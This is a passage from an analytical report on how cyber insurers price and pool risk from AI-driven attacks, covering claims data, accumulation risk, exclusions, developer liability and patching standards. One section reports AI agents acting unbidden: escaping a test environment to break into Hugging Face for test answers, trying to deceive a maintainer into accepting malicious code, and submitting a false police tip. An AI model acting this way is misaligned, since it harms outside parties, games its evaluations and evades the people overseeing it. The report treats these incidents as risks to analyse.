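| Business email compromise (getting into an inbox) | 0.47 | $27,000 | $130 |
| Everything else | 0.33 | about $69,000 | $230 |
| All claims | 1.54 | $116,000 | $1,790 |

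The insurer then adjusts the price for each client's size, industry and defences. According to Coalition's *After Mythos*, most insurers have done this for the past decade by using a questionnaire and an outside scan at each yearly renewal, and they don't check again until the next renewal unless there is a claim.

An AI attacker would first affect how often clients make claims. Coalition's clients with more than $100 million in revenue made 5.72 claims per 100 policies, while those with less than $25 million made 1.21. Large firms have more staff and systems to attack, but part of the gap probably exists because skilled attackers were scarce and had better targets than small firms. With an average loss of $77,000 per claim, a small firm's policy costs the insurer about $930 a year in claims. If AI attackers raised small firms' claim rate to that of large firms, this would rise to about $4,400.

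AI attackers could raise or lower severity, the average loss per claim. A faster intruder may do more damage before anyone reacts, but if attackers add many small victims, the average loss can fall while the total rises. Price adjustments for defences could also become less accurate, because insurers learned from human intrusions which questionnaire answers predict claims. Sanjose (2026), in *Cyberattack tactics are outpacing what renewal forms ask*, reported in November that ransomware gangs had already changed how they get in.

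Past claims are slow to reflect such a change. If the frequency of claims doubles in one year, an insurer that averages the last three years will raise its estimate by only a third. Lawsuits against a client can also take years to settle. *US Cyber Insurance Market Sees Flat Premium* (Hemenway, 2026) reports that AM Best, which rates insurers' finances, saw signs of eventual "adverse development" in the US market, meaning that old claims end up costing more than insurers set aside for them. Chubb's *2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026) notes that class-action suits now often follow a breach within days, so insurers learn of these claims sooner but still don't know how much they will cost.

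### If attacks double after renewal

On the $3,000 premium, an insurer might expect $1,800 in claims and $900 in expenses, leaving $300 for capital and profit. If claim frequency doubles the day after a client renews, expected claims rise to $3,600 and the insurer can expect to lose $1,500 on the policy. It usually can't raise the price until the next renewal, when it would have to charge $4,800 to restore its $300 margin.

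Most insurers have policies renewing all year round. On the day of the doubling, the average policy has six months left at the old price, and the insurer keeps selling at the old price until it notices. The shortfall is then

shortfall per policy = extra claims per year × (years taken to reprice + ½)

| Time taken to notice and reprice | Shortfall per policy | Years of the $300 margin |
|---|---|---|
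| None | $900 | 3 |
| Six months | $1,800 | 6 |
| One year | $2,700 | 9 |

An insurer with 12,000 policies would expect about 15 claims a month, so it would almost certainly notice a jump to 31. If the increase affected only one industry, in which the insurer had 500 clients, it would expect about eight claims a year from them and could mistake a doubling for chance for months. Competition can delay the response further, since the first insurer to charge $4,800 will lose clients to insurers that still charge $3,000.

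### Prices in 2026

The insurance broker Marsh publishes a quarterly index that compares insurance rates with those a year earlier. In the third quarter of 2026, the latest available, cyber rates fell 4% worldwide, the 13th quarterly decline in a row, as Hemenway (2026) reports in *Global Commercial Insurance Rates Drop 5% in Q3; Signs of Stabilization*. US rates were flat after a run of declines.

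Rates also fell by 4% worldwide in the second quarter, according to *Global Commercial Insurance Rates Extend Decline in Q2 2026* (2026). Regional falls ranged from 2% in the United States to 14% in India, the Middle East and Africa. In Britain, rates fell by 7% on average in the first quarter and by 19% for firms with revenues of £1 billion to £5 billion. A Marsh broker called the British market "a bit of a bloodbath" (Dyson, 2026).

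In October, JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, warned that AI had raised cyber risk tenfold. Sellers (2026), in *Dimon says AI cyber risk is up tenfold*, observed that insurers' rates did not reflect the warnings. If Dimon were right and claims rose in proportion, Coalition's average client would cost about $17,900 a year in claims, so no insurer charging close to the current price can expect claims to rise that much.

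The rating agency S&P believes that risk has risen, but by much less than that. S&P Global Ratings' *Soft Market, Hard Reality* calls the market a paradox. Attacks are growing and AI makes them cheaper, yet rates have fallen because insurers have plenty of capital and are competing hard. The report sets out two scenarios. In the first, insurers raise rates gradually and keep their combined ratio (claims plus expenses as a percentage of premiums) below 100%. In the second, they keep underpricing, their profits shrink over one to two years, and they then have to raise premiums sharply, offer less cover and tighten their requirements, possibly after several years of losses.

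S&P thought the gradual scenario more likely, mainly because US rates were falling more slowly, and those rates have since stopped falling. But in September, *Cyber rates keep falling* (Snape, 2026) reported rising US loss ratios (claims as a percentage of premiums). *US cyber rates plateau after 13 quarters of decline* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that S&P now forecasts rising combined ratios worldwide. S&P says US rates may rise in the second half of 2027 and expects insurers in Europe to remain under pressure.

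### What the claims show

Falling prices look reasonable on Coalition's figures. Its claim frequency rose 3% in 2025 but its average loss fell 19%, so the expected cost per policy fell by about 17%. Recamara's *Cyber premiums are falling as AI attacks accelerate* cites data from the broker Lockton showing that average cyber premiums fell by about 11% over the same year. If an insurer with Coalition's claims charged $3,000 per policy after an 11% cut, claims would have taken 60% of its premiums, down from 64% the year before, and it would have kept about the same amount per policy after claims.

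The average loss fell partly because cheap email claims became more common and expensive transfer frauds became less common. Based on Coalition's growth rates for the three main kinds of claim, this shift explains only about a sixth of the fall. Each kind of claim also became cheaper. Ransomware gangs raised their average demand by 47%, to over $1 million, but 86% of victims refused to pay.

Coalition's clients are not typical, however. Its *2025 Cyber Claims Report* (2025) says that they make 73% fewer claims than the industry average, and credits how Coalition chooses clients and helps protect them. National figures for 2024 look much worse. The *2025 Cybersecurity Insurance Report* (2025) from NAIC, the association of US state insurance regulators, shows that claims reported to US insurers rose by almost 40%, to nearly 50,000, while premiums fell from $7.25 billion to $7.08 billion and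 the number of policies barely changed. Claim counts don't measure cost, though, and Risk & Insurance's *Global Cyber Insurance Market Holds Stable Outlook Despite Softening Rates* (2026) reports that AM Best saw only a slight rise in the global loss ratio over three years.

AI is probably now affecting one kind of claim, email compromise. Woods (2026), in *AI Is Changing Cybercrime*, writes that overall claim frequency at Coalition was fairly stable from 2022 through 2025, but email-compromise claims rose 30% in late 2025 and kept rising in 2026. Woods sees growing evidence that AI automation is contributing. These attacks used to require someone to write the messages, steal the passwords and read through the inbox for anything valuable. Criminals can now rent an AI-enabled service, EvilTokens, to help with phishing.

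These claims cost the least of any in the table. If their frequency rose 30% for a whole year, the expected cost of a policy would rise by about $38, or 2%. But about half of transfer frauds begin with a compromised inbox, and if those also rose 30%, the total increase would be about $110, or 6%. That didn't happen in 2025, when the frequency of transfer fraud fell by 18%. A 30% rise in ransomware claims would add about $250.

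The insurer Coalition warned in November that AI attacks could raise claims and premiums as email compromise and financial fraud become more frequent (Underhill, 2026, *Coalition: AI Cyberattacks Could Raise Insurance Claims*). Coalition profits if clients take the threat seriously, but an insurer also has a reason not to tell regulators and investors that its prices may be too low.

### What insurers assume about AI

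Insurers mostly expect AI to produce more of the kinds of losses they already know. Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Insurance at a Crossroads* (2026) attributes this view to Swiss Re, a reinsurer (a company that insures insurers). Claims so far support it. In one case this year from the insurer Coalition, an employee sent $190,000 to criminals after a video call with a deepfake of the parent company's chief executive. The method was new, but the insurer can count the loss as ordinary transfer fraud.

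If that view is right, an insurer can keep its existing model and raise the frequency it assumes, but it can't determine from old claims how large the increase should be. *Does Project Glasswing Expose P&C Industry's Glass Jaw?*, by Weiss, suggests that actuaries reconsider their frequency assumptions.

CyberCube's *Cyber Insurance in the Age of Claude Mythos* (2026) gives some actual numbers. CyberCube models cyber losses for insurers, and it published the odds in its models that a year's loss ratio would exceed the insurer's plan. The last column assumes that the insurer planned for a loss ratio of 60%:

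| Rise in loss ratio above plan | Modelled chance | Rise in claims cost needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 25% | 17% |
| 20 points | 10% | 33% |
| 30 points | low single digits | 50% |

Doubling the frequency would add 60 points. An insurer that relies on these odds allows for a moderately bad year but treats a doubling as very unlikely. CyberCube wrote this soon after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which it called a good reason to review its assumptions. Insurers can also choose a "High" setting in CyberCube's catastrophe model, meant for periods when attacks become easier. In October researchers disclosed PHP2Shell, a pair of critical flaws in PHP, the language behind many websites. CyberCube noted afterwards that the flaws had not caused a catastrophe but that more such events were coming.

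Moody's, another rating agency, does not expect fully autonomous, self-adapting malware for another three to five years, though Recamara reports that Moody's sees early signs of autonomous attacks. A policy lasts only a year, so if Moody's is right, insurers can leave such malware out of their prices for at least the next few renewals.

But claims could double long before malware becomes fully autonomous. The espionage group GTG-20006 had already largely automated the work of rebuilding its malware to evade detection. If open-weight models keep to their usual lag, anyone will be able to run one as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra by March to June 2027. A policy sold in December 2026 would cover at least the following six months, so the insurer has to set its price before it knows how many criminals will use such a model.

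### The ransomware precedent

Insurers have already been through one sudden change in attackers' methods. CyberCube says claims spiked throughout 2019, after the discovery of a Windows flaw called BlueKeep and the spread of ransomware-as-a-service, in which developers rent their ransomware to other criminals. CyberCube's team saw this as it happened, but insurers collectively faced the losses only in early 2020, when their annual results showed that the average US loss ratio had risen by 30 points.

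Rates then rose sharply in 2020 and 2021. The increases slowed in 2022 and early 2023, and rates have fallen every quarter since the third quarter of 2023 (S&P Global, 2025). Insurance Insider's *Global cyber market returns to profitability after two years* reports that the market needed two years of higher rates and tighter terms to become profitable again.

Prices first rose sharply about a year after the first bad losses, and insurers became profitable about three years after those losses. Insurers raised prices quickly once they had seen a full year's accounts, but changed their rules for choosing clients more slowly. The early reports of ransomware-as-a-service had not been enough to raise prices.

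If the precedent holds, the timing of price rises depends on when the new losses begin. If they began with the email claims of late 2025, prices should start rising about now, but those claims may be too small to have that effect. Britain's NCSC dates its "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks to September 2026. With a year's lag, prices would rise in late 2027, in line with S&P's forecast. If serious losses begin only after stronger open-weight models appear in spring 2027, prices would rise in 2028.

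This is a single precedent, and AI losses may build up more slowly. Insurers could hardly ignore a 30-point jump, but they might not raise prices over a few extra points a year while competing for clients. Famous incidents don't seem to be enough to raise prices either. The 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover stopped production for over a month, yet rates kept falling, partly because some of that year's high-profile victims had little or no insurance. On this evidence, insurers respond to claims they have paid, so we would expect the flat prices of late 2026 whether or not AI attackers are about to cause large losses.

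### Why insurers think their prices are adequate

Insurers and brokers told Dyson in mid-2026 that prices were still sufficient. Rates remain above pre-2019 levels, and a Marsh broker described British claims as relatively benign. Christopher Burgess of the insurer Markel said the industry had seen little of the mass claims it fears from AI agents. This is weak evidence about claims in 2027, but insurers also have arguments that do not depend on attackers staying the same.

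One reason is that insurers' clients are better protected. S&P credits faster detection, stricter security requirements and greater investment by clients with limiting losses while attacks increased. Coalition's figures support this, since financial firms are obvious targets but had among the lowest average losses, at $64,000. Virtual private networks, which staff use to connect from outside, were involved in 59% of ransomware cases where investigators could confirm the targeted technology. Insurers can often spot a badly maintained one from the internet. The AI attackers that the NCSC has seen also use familiar weaknesses, so the same controls should still stop many of them. Those controls may be less effective against a model like GPT-6.2 Astra, which solved AISI's hardest cyber range despite its automated controls.

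Yearly renewal also limits the damage, because an insurer is never committed to a bad price for more than twelve months. David Warr of QBE told Dyson that if claims kept becoming more frequent, he would expect the market to respond, one industry at a time where necessary. But in the earlier example, an insurer that noticed the doubling immediately still lost three years' margin before it had repriced every policy. At that insurer's starting premium of $3,000, claims can rise by 17% before it starts losing money, but after one 4% price cut they can rise by only 10%.

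The third defence is for insurers to be selective about their clients. Vanessa Leemans of Axa XL said her company declines clients when the price isn't adequate, and S&P found insurers withdrawing from badly performing groups of clients or charging them more. Selection works well for the insurer that does it but less well for the market as a whole, because a firm that one insurer turns away may buy from a less careful competitor.

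Coalition expects careful insurers to take the good clients this way, leaving other insurers with shrinking profits well before average prices move. It argues that insurers can no longer set prices from yearly questionnaires and must monitor clients continuously. Coalition sells such monitoring, but its reasoning fits the lag in the worked example, because monitoring shortens the time an insurer takes to notice a change.

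Claims data doesn't include firms that no insurer accepts or firms that never buy a policy. The BIS report on cyber insurance describes small and medium-sized businesses as the most underinsured commercial customers. If AI attackers start with small firms that human criminals ignored, many of the first losses will fall on firms without insurance, so insurers will see fewer early signs.

### Wrong beliefs or spare capital?

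A low premium can mean that the insurer underestimates attackers, or that it judges them correctly and accepts a smaller profit. Suppose that AI has raised the true expected claims in the worked example from $1,800 to $1,980, and that two insurers both charge $2,880, which is 4% less than before:

| | Expected claims | Expenses | Expected margin | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misjudges attackers | $1,680 | $900 | $300 | $2,880 |
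| Has spare capital | $1,980 | $900 | $0 | $2,880 |

Both insurers will make no profit on average, but only the one with spare capital knows this. Better information about AI attackers would change the other insurer's price, but it would not affect the price set by the insurer with spare capital until capital became scarce. Similarly, better information did not remove the externality in Gordon and Loeb's model.

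Most of the evidence suggests that cyber insurance prices fell in 2026 because insurers had plenty of capital. Property insurance prices fell 10% in the third quarter, more than twice as much as cyber prices, and misjudging hackers would not explain that drop. Marsh attributes the general decline to strong profits, excess capital, cheaper reinsurance and better investment returns. Insurers have also been adding cover while cutting prices, which they would do to win clients whatever they thought of AI.

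Marsh reports that insurers were scrutinising AI-related cyber risks more closely in the third quarter. Without that concern, cyber rates might have fallen as fast as property rates. But the odds CyberCube published in April imply that a doubling of claims is unlikely, so surplus capital could be hiding mistaken beliefs about the risk. Those mistakes would become visible only when claims rose, or when capital became scarce and insurers had to earn a full margin on expected claims.

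In both rows of the table, the premium fell by 4% while the expected cost of attacks rose by 10%. A finance director who took the cheaper renewal as a sign of lower risk would therefore be wrong, whether the insurer had cut the premium because of surplus capital or because of wrong beliefs.

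## Who pays when one attack hits many firms, or when no person ordered it?

One bad year can ruin an insurer even if it has estimated its average claims correctly. The average depends on how often clients are attacked and how much each attack costs, but losses in the worst year also depend on how many clients are hit together. Insurers use the term "accumulation risk" for the risk that one event causes losses under many policies at once.

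### The same average with a much worse bad year

Take an insurer with 1,000 policies. Each client has a 1.5% chance per year of a $100,000 loss, so the insurer expects to pay $1.5 million a year. The spread around that average depends on ρ, the correlation between any two clients' losses, which is zero if the losses are independent. For n policies,

standard deviation = σ × √(n × [1 + (n − 1)ρ])

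where σ is the standard deviation for a single policy, here about $12,155.

| Policies | Expected losses | Standard deviation, independent losses | Standard deviation, correlation of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $1.5 million | $0.38 million | $2.74 million |
| 10,000 | $15 million | $1.2 million | $27.2 million |

When losses are independent, selling more policies makes an insurer safer, because the standard deviation of its total losses falls from 26% of expected losses to 8%. But a correlation of only 0.05 between losses keeps the standard deviation above 180% of expected losses, no matter how many policies the insurer sells.

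A rare shared event could produce that correlation. Suppose that in 99 years out of 100 each client has a 1.2% chance of a loss, and in the remaining year an event hits 28.5% of them. The insurer pays about $1.2 million in a normal year and $28.5 million in the bad one. There is a 90% chance that ten years of claims would include no such event. In that case, an insurer relying on those claims would underestimate its average losses by nearly a fifth.

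The insurer also needs capital to survive the bad year. If capital costs 8% a year, holding the extra $27 million costs $2,160 per policy. If losses were independent, holding capital equal to three standard deviations of total losses would cost $92 per policy. The $3,000 premium in the earlier pricing example left $300 for capital and profit, which would cover the cost of capital for independent losses but not for the shared event.

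### How parallel attackers raise the correlation

Human attackers' limited time has helped keep losses independent. Suppose 10,000 firms use a program with a newly published flaw, 300 of them are this insurer's clients, and the fix takes two weeks to reach them. At the pace in the earlier example, ten people could attack 140 firms in that time, including about four of the insurer's clients. If one attempt in ten succeeds, the insurer expects less than one claim.

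AI agents could attack all 10,000 firms on the first day for $1 million, at $100 per attempt. The same success rate would produce 30 claims worth $3 million, twice what the insurer expected to pay all year. An exploit that works against one copy of a program will often work against others, so the success rate could be much higher. At 50%, the claims would reach $15 million.

AI attackers don't always have this effect. If they used unrelated flaws and doubled each client's yearly risk to 3%, expected losses would double to $3 million, but the standard deviation would rise only to $0.54 million. A higher premium would cover the increase. A widely shared flaw doesn't always lead to mass losses either, as PHP2Shell showed in October.

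A single break-in at a supplier can cause losses at many of its customers at once. Three firms controlled 70% of the world's cloud infrastructure in 2024, and three process 97% of credit card transactions, according to a study by the reinsurer Swiss Re and the London School of Economics described by Hinton (2026), in *Swiss Re*. Some insurers competing for clients have extended their cover for income lost when a supplier is attacked. S&P Global Ratings warns that this adds meaningfully to the risk of one event leading to many claims.

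AI companies are becoming shared suppliers too. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026), by Nagaraj and Lee, economists in the US Federal Reserve system, models a group of firms whose agents all run on one AI model. A fault in the AI model hits them together, and adding more firms does not dilute the risk. If the attacker's reward grows with the number of users while the cost of the attack stays fixed, a popular AI model becomes a more attractive target. Externalities also lead each firm to spend too little on prevention. The paper uses illustrative numbers, so it describes how the risk behaves but does not estimate its size.

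### From insurers to reinsurers and bond investors

Insurers pass much of their cyber risk to reinsurers, most often through a quota share, in which the reinsurer takes a fixed share of both premiums and claims. A 50% quota share would still leave the insurer in the example paying over $14 million in the bad year. A stop-loss contract, in which the reinsurer pays for yearly claims above a threshold, would protect the insurer better. With a threshold of $3 million and a high enough limit, the insurer would pay no more than $3 million a year in claims. S&P reports that quota shares still dominate but that reinsurers are increasingly offering stop-loss contracts.

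Reinsurers are helped in absorbing a year of heavy cyber losses by also covering hurricanes and earthquakes, which seldom coincide with a cyber catastrophe, so the same capital can back all of these risks. Taking on cyber risk from more insurers helps much less if those insurers' clients all depend on the same three cloud companies. Reinsurers can buy reinsurance themselves, but they pass on only a limited part of their cyber risk, and only a few companies are involved.

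Catastrophe bonds bring in outside investors, who put up money in advance, earn interest on it and lose some or all of it if a specified disaster happens. S&P found that, as of 13 July 2026, cyber bonds made up 1.3% of the outstanding catastrophe bond market and 0.19% of that year's new issues. The only new cyber bond, a $35 million issue from the reinsurer Hannover Re, would cover little more than one bad year for the insurer with 1,000 policies. It pays out on major cloud outages, so it would not cover thousands of break-ins that left the cloud running.

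S&P attributes the lack of new bonds mainly to cheap reinsurance. Investors are also cautious, partly because cyber claims develop slowly and can tie up investors' money. If reinsurance became scarce after a catastrophe, insurers would have more reason to issue bonds, but those bonds would cover only later catastrophes.

### What the catastrophe models include

Artemis' *AI treated as force-multiplier for cyber losses. Introduces aggregation, correlation risks* reports CyberCube's view that insurers treat AI only as a multiplier of familiar losses, so their existing frameworks leave out some AI-related points of failure, such as a company that supplies models to many insured firms. CyberCube thinks whether insurers need to add these depends on how much firms come to rely on AI for critical operations. Artemis, which covers the catastrophe bond market, adds that bonds already sold may carry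 some risk that nobody modelled.

The assumptions about attackers may need to change sooner. In *Agentic AI attacks could drive higher cyber claim frequency, experts warn* (Snape, 2026), CyberCube's William Altman says that models that assume attackers must choose their targets need re-evaluating. He was discussing JADEPUFFER, an extortion campaign in which a person picked the target and an AI agent did the rest, from reconnaissance to the ransom demand. Altman called it "an early signal to weigh in pricing, not yet a trend of losses".

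Altman also expects some attacks to cause damage before anyone can detect and contain them. A client's ability to recover could then affect the size of a claim more than its preventive controls do. In that case, an insurer that asks mainly about prevention would be choosing clients on the wrong evidence.

### Should the state cover the worst losses?

Swiss Re and the London School of Economics argue that extreme cyber accumulation "by definition" exceeds what private companies can bear, and call for governments to share the risk with insurers, reinsurers and bond investors. The definition sets no threshold for the size of the loss, and Swiss Re would benefit if governments took over the riskiest part of its business. But the capital costs in the example support the general argument, because few clients would pay an extra $2,160 on a $3,000 policy to cover an event that might never happen.

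AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* proposes adapting the terrorism insurance programme that the United States set up in 2002, after the September 11 attacks. In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare this kind of government backstop with five other ways of handling the failure of a widely used AI model. They consider it the strongest option when private capital can't cover the maximum loss, but also the one that most encourages carelessness. It would need deductibles and rules against free-riding, and they expect it to form last because no AI catastrophe has yet forced governments to act.

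The effect on incentives can be large. If the state paid all of the example insurer's losses above $3 million a year, the insurer's expected losses would fall by about 17%. If the state charged nothing for this cover, premiums could fall by a similar proportion, and clients would have less reason to avoid shared suppliers even though the danger had not changed.

A backstop for insurers also does little for people without insurance. AIUC, which sells AI insurance, estimates that an AI catastrophe could cause about $100 billion in direct damage, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*. Insurance now covers 1% of cyber losses. If it covered the same share of this damage, insurers and the backstop would together pay $1 billion, and victims would bear the other $99 billion. The insured share might be higher if the catastrophe mostly hit large firms.

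### Exclusions that depend on who attacked

Insurers can also limit their total losses from a single attack by refusing to cover certain events. Cyber policies commonly exclude war and some state-backed attacks, which can damage thousands of firms at once. The insurer normally has to prove that an exclusion applies, so it needs evidence of who was behind the attack.

Suppose ten clients suffer state-backed attacks that fall under the exclusion. If investigators can prove the state's involvement in eight cases, the insurer pays for two. If they can prove it in only three, the insurer pays for seven under the same wording. AI could make state involvement harder to prove, because AI attackers leave fewer of the human traces that investigators rely on. GTG-1002 left records with Anthropic, but a group running an open-weight model on private machines would leave none with any AI company.

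An exclusion meant to protect insurers from a mass attack may therefore protect them less when the attackers use AI. Clients could benefit from this, but a firm that needs money to rebuild its systems could also spend a long time arguing with its insurer over who attacked it.

### Exclusions for AI, and policies that don't mention it

Some insurers have started to exclude AI-related losses. In September, Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson of RAND, an American research institute, published a study of the policy forms that insurers file with US state regulators. *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses* (Hinton, 2026) describes their findings. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms, introduced optional exclusions in January for injury and property damage caused by generative AI. Its standard forms appear in more than 80% of US property and casualty policies, but RAND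 has no data on how many insurers adopted the exclusions. The insurer Berkley filed a much broader exclusion that applies to almost any use of AI and to a company's public statements about its AI.

Other insurers cover AI explicitly. Coalition, for example, has covered AI-related security failures and deepfake payment fraud since March 2024. RAND found that the largest group neither covers nor excludes AI losses by name. Their policies may still cover such losses, but a dispute is more likely. RAND identified this group by elimination, so its size is less certain than the wording of the filed exclusions.

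Leung and colleagues used public statements and marketing material as well as filings. They checked 26 insurance products against 55 AI threats and found 461 combinations on which an insurer had taken an identifiable position. The insurer promised cover in about 53% of these, was silent in 27% and excluded the threat in 20%. The study included 14 of the 26 products because they offered AI cover, so these shares do not contradict RAND's finding. They also describe what insurers advertise, which may be more generous than what their contracts pay. None of the products covered losses that accumulate across many insurers.

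When a criminal uses AI to break into a client's network, it may not matter much that the client's cyber policy doesn't mention AI. The policy covers unauthorised access, so the client can claim whether a person or an agent typed the commands. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) reports that cyber insurers are mostly clarifying their wording rather than adding exclusions. Beazley launched an amendment of this sort in September, according to Insurance Age's *Beazley addresses rise in AI-related cyber threats with new endorsement* (2026). CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* argues that insurers are regulating AI "by withdrawal". That description fits the exclusions in general liability policies better than it fits cyber insurance.

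An insurer that adds up only its cyber policies could underestimate what one AI failure would cost it, because other policies that neither explicitly include nor exclude AI losses may also have to pay. The insurer AXA XL and the consultancy S-RM set out four AI losses that would each involve different policies: a deepfake payment fraud, a data breach, a harmful error in an AI's output, and an outage at an AI provider. *One AI Failure, Four Policies* (Hinton, 2026) points out that their report does not specify which policy would pay for which loss.

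Insurers have made the mistake of leaving coverage unclear before. NotPetya, destructive malware that spread around the world in 2017, led to claims under policies written without cyberattacks in mind. Lloyd's, the London insurance market, required its property reinsurance contracts to state by 2020 whether they covered such losses. If insurers take as long to clarify their AI wording after a disaster, they could write three more years of ambiguous policies.

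Cyber insurers are also discussing exclusions for events in which one AI model or platform contributes to losses at many firms. These exclusions would protect insurers from the kind of bad year in the example, but each client would have to bear its own loss.

### Attacks that nobody ordered

All of these policies were written with a human attacker in mind, but in 2026 several AI agents acted against outside systems without anyone telling them to. In July, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped a restricted environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Snape reports that they were trying to get the answers to a security test. They reached internal datasets and credentials, but Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered its public models or data.

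Later that month, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found unsanctioned behaviour in its own tests. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs, including an attempt to deceive the maintainer of a public open-source project into accepting malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the safeguards against misuse. It isn't sure whether the agents understood that their targets were real.

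*A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (Ortutay, 2026) records that these disclosures continued into the autumn. In October, Anthropic said in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. The company considered the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

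These incidents are a poor basis for estimating claim frequency. Nine of the ten AISI runs that went wrong involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, or about 21% of the 43 times AISI ran that model. But AISI had removed the usual safeguards, and some of the tasks were misconfigured so that they seemed impossible without going out of bounds. The runs also weren't independent, because one agent left public messages and instructions that later agents found and used. If agents outside a laboratory did the same, one incident could lead to claims from several firms.

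### Cover when there is no criminal

A firm in Hugging Face's position has the simplest claim, because someone else's software entered its systems without permission and caused the same kinds of loss as a thief would. Even so, insurers are reviewing whether an autonomous system meets their policies' definition of an attacker. A war exclusion would be hard to apply, since no state was involved, and the lack of a motive should not matter if the policy requires only that the access was unauthorised.

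A claim is harder to make when the firm's own agent causes the damage. Claims Journal gives the example of a company that lets an agent into its network to fix vulnerabilities. The agent exploits one of them, moves through other systems and exposes private data. Because the company gave it access, there may have been no unauthorised entry for the policy to cover. The insurer QBE says its cyber policies still cover losses when an AI-related event leads to a conventional cyber incident. But if an agent works as designed and makes an expensive decision, some insurers may say no cyber event took place.

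One of Anthropic's cases is even less like a normal cyber claim. Fortune reported in October that Claude had submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. A false tip about a real person could lead to a lawsuit even if the agent hacked nothing. The firm running the agent might have to claim under its general liability policy, but insurers have begun to exclude AI from such policies.

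### Liability when the developer is known

An insurer that pays a ransomware victim can rarely recover the money from the criminals. After an incident like the one at Hugging Face, an insurer could take over its client's legal claim against an identifiable developer with billions of dollars in revenue. To win a negligence case, it would usually have to show that the developer had failed to take reasonable care.

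That requirement affects how much a developer will spend to contain its agents. Suppose an escape would cause $1 million of damage, and a $500,000 precaution would prevent it. If victims have a 30% chance of proving negligence, the developer expects to pay $300,000 and saves money by skipping the precaution, leaving aside legal fees and its reputation. Strict liability makes the developer pay whether or not it was careless, so the precaution is worth buying. LawAI's *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI* recommends strict liability for some AI harms and compulsory insurance for some uses of AI.

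Several organisations may be to blame. In AISI's incident, one organisation had built the model and another had chosen the task, opened the internet connection and switched off the safeguards. A business using a commercial agent might blame the agent's developer, while the developer might blame the instructions the agent was given. The developer of an open-weight model is known, but victims may be unable to show which model attacked them or who started it.

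A single court ruling could settle some of these questions for many firms at once. RAND describes this as a legal shock, in which a ruling makes a widespread AI practice grounds for lawsuits against many companies. If a court held firms strictly liable for their agents' intrusions, insurers with silent policies could face claims that their premiums didn't account for.

Holding developers liable would also shift the accumulation risk to them without removing it. If a faulty agent caused $100,000 of damage at each of 10,000 firms, the claims against its developer would total $1 billion. AIUC's liability policy, one of the larger ones that Leung and colleagues list, is for $50 million, or 5% of that. The developer would have to pay the rest itself, and any losses it couldn't pay would fall back on the victims and their insurers.

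*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes that the leading AI developers set up a jointly owned insurer, which would enforce safety standards and review members' incidents. With only a handful of members, it could not spread a billion-dollar loss widely. But each member could lose money from the others' mistakes and would therefore have a reason to check how they test and contain their agents.

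## Which attacker do security standards and regulations assume?

Firms accused of carelessness after a breach often point to a security standard they met, and insurers use the same standards to choose clients. Few standards describe the attacker they are meant to stop, but their deadlines imply assumptions about how fast that attacker works. A rule that gives firms a month to install a fix is adequate only if attackers usually need more than a month to turn the flaw into an attack and reach the firm.

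### The intervals in force

Businesses that handle payment cards must meet PCI DSS, a standard from a council that the big card companies founded. PCI SSC's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2025) requires them to install fixes for critical flaws within one month of release. Each firm ranks its own flaws and sets its own deadlines for the less serious ones. The guidance gives 60 days for high-risk flaws and 90 for the rest as examples. Firms must also scan for vulnerabilities at least every three months and run a penetration test at least once a year.

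The guidance on penetration tests comes closest to describing an attacker, stating that attackers "spend a lot of time finding external and internal vulnerabilities". This fairly describes a human intruder, but GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on AISI's hardest corporate range took 15.4 hours. The standard also anticipates automated attacks, such as password-guessing software, but these repeat one simple action and do not plan.

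Software suppliers show business customers a SOC 2 report on their security controls. The supplier designs these controls, so it decides which attacker they should stop. An accountancy firm examines them against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, which set no interval for patching or scanning. In the fuller (Type 2) version, the firm also checks whether the controls worked over a period, usually three to twelve months. A supplier that promises to fix critical flaws within 45 days, and does so, can get a clean report.

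US federal agencies have some of the shortest deadlines for fixing security flaws. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, which are flaws already used in an attack. Its older rules allowed 15 days for flaws in internet-facing systems and about two weeks for flaws in the catalogue, according to Automox. In June 2026, CISA replaced both rules with *BOD 26-04* (2026), which sets each deadline based on whether the system is publicly exposed, whether the flaw is in the catalogue, whether an attacker could automate every step of the exploit, and whether a successful exploit gives total or only partial control.

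The new deadlines run from 3 to 60 days, and agencies may leave the least urgent flaws until the next major upgrade, as Inside Privacy explains. Known exploited flaws that give an attacker total control have a three-day deadline, according to Tenable, and agencies must also check whether an intruder has already used them. VPN Central's *CISA Requires Federal Agencies to Patch Highest-Risk Vulnerabilities* reports that agencies have 180 days to comply in full, which gives them until 7 December.

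The European Union has three main cybersecurity laws. NIS2 covers essential and important organisations, such as power companies and hospitals. DORA, the Digital Operational Resilience Act, covers financial firms. The Cyber Resilience Act covers makers of products with digital parts. Its reporting duties began in September 2026, and most of its other duties begin in December 2027.

| Rules | Fixing flaws | Scans and tests | Reports to the authorities |
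|---|---|---|---|
| PCI DSS | One month if critical | Scans every three months, penetration test every year | Left to the card companies |
| SOC 2 | Supplier decides | Supplier decides | None |
| US federal directive | 3 to 60 days, or at the next upgrade | Continuing scans by CISA | Internal report on possible intrusion advised within 72 hours |
| NIS2 | No fixed interval | No fixed interval | 24 hours, 72 hours, then one month |
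| DORA | No fixed interval | For critical systems, weekly scans and yearly tests; for selected firms, a simulated attack every three years | 4 hours after classing an incident as major, 72 hours, then one month |
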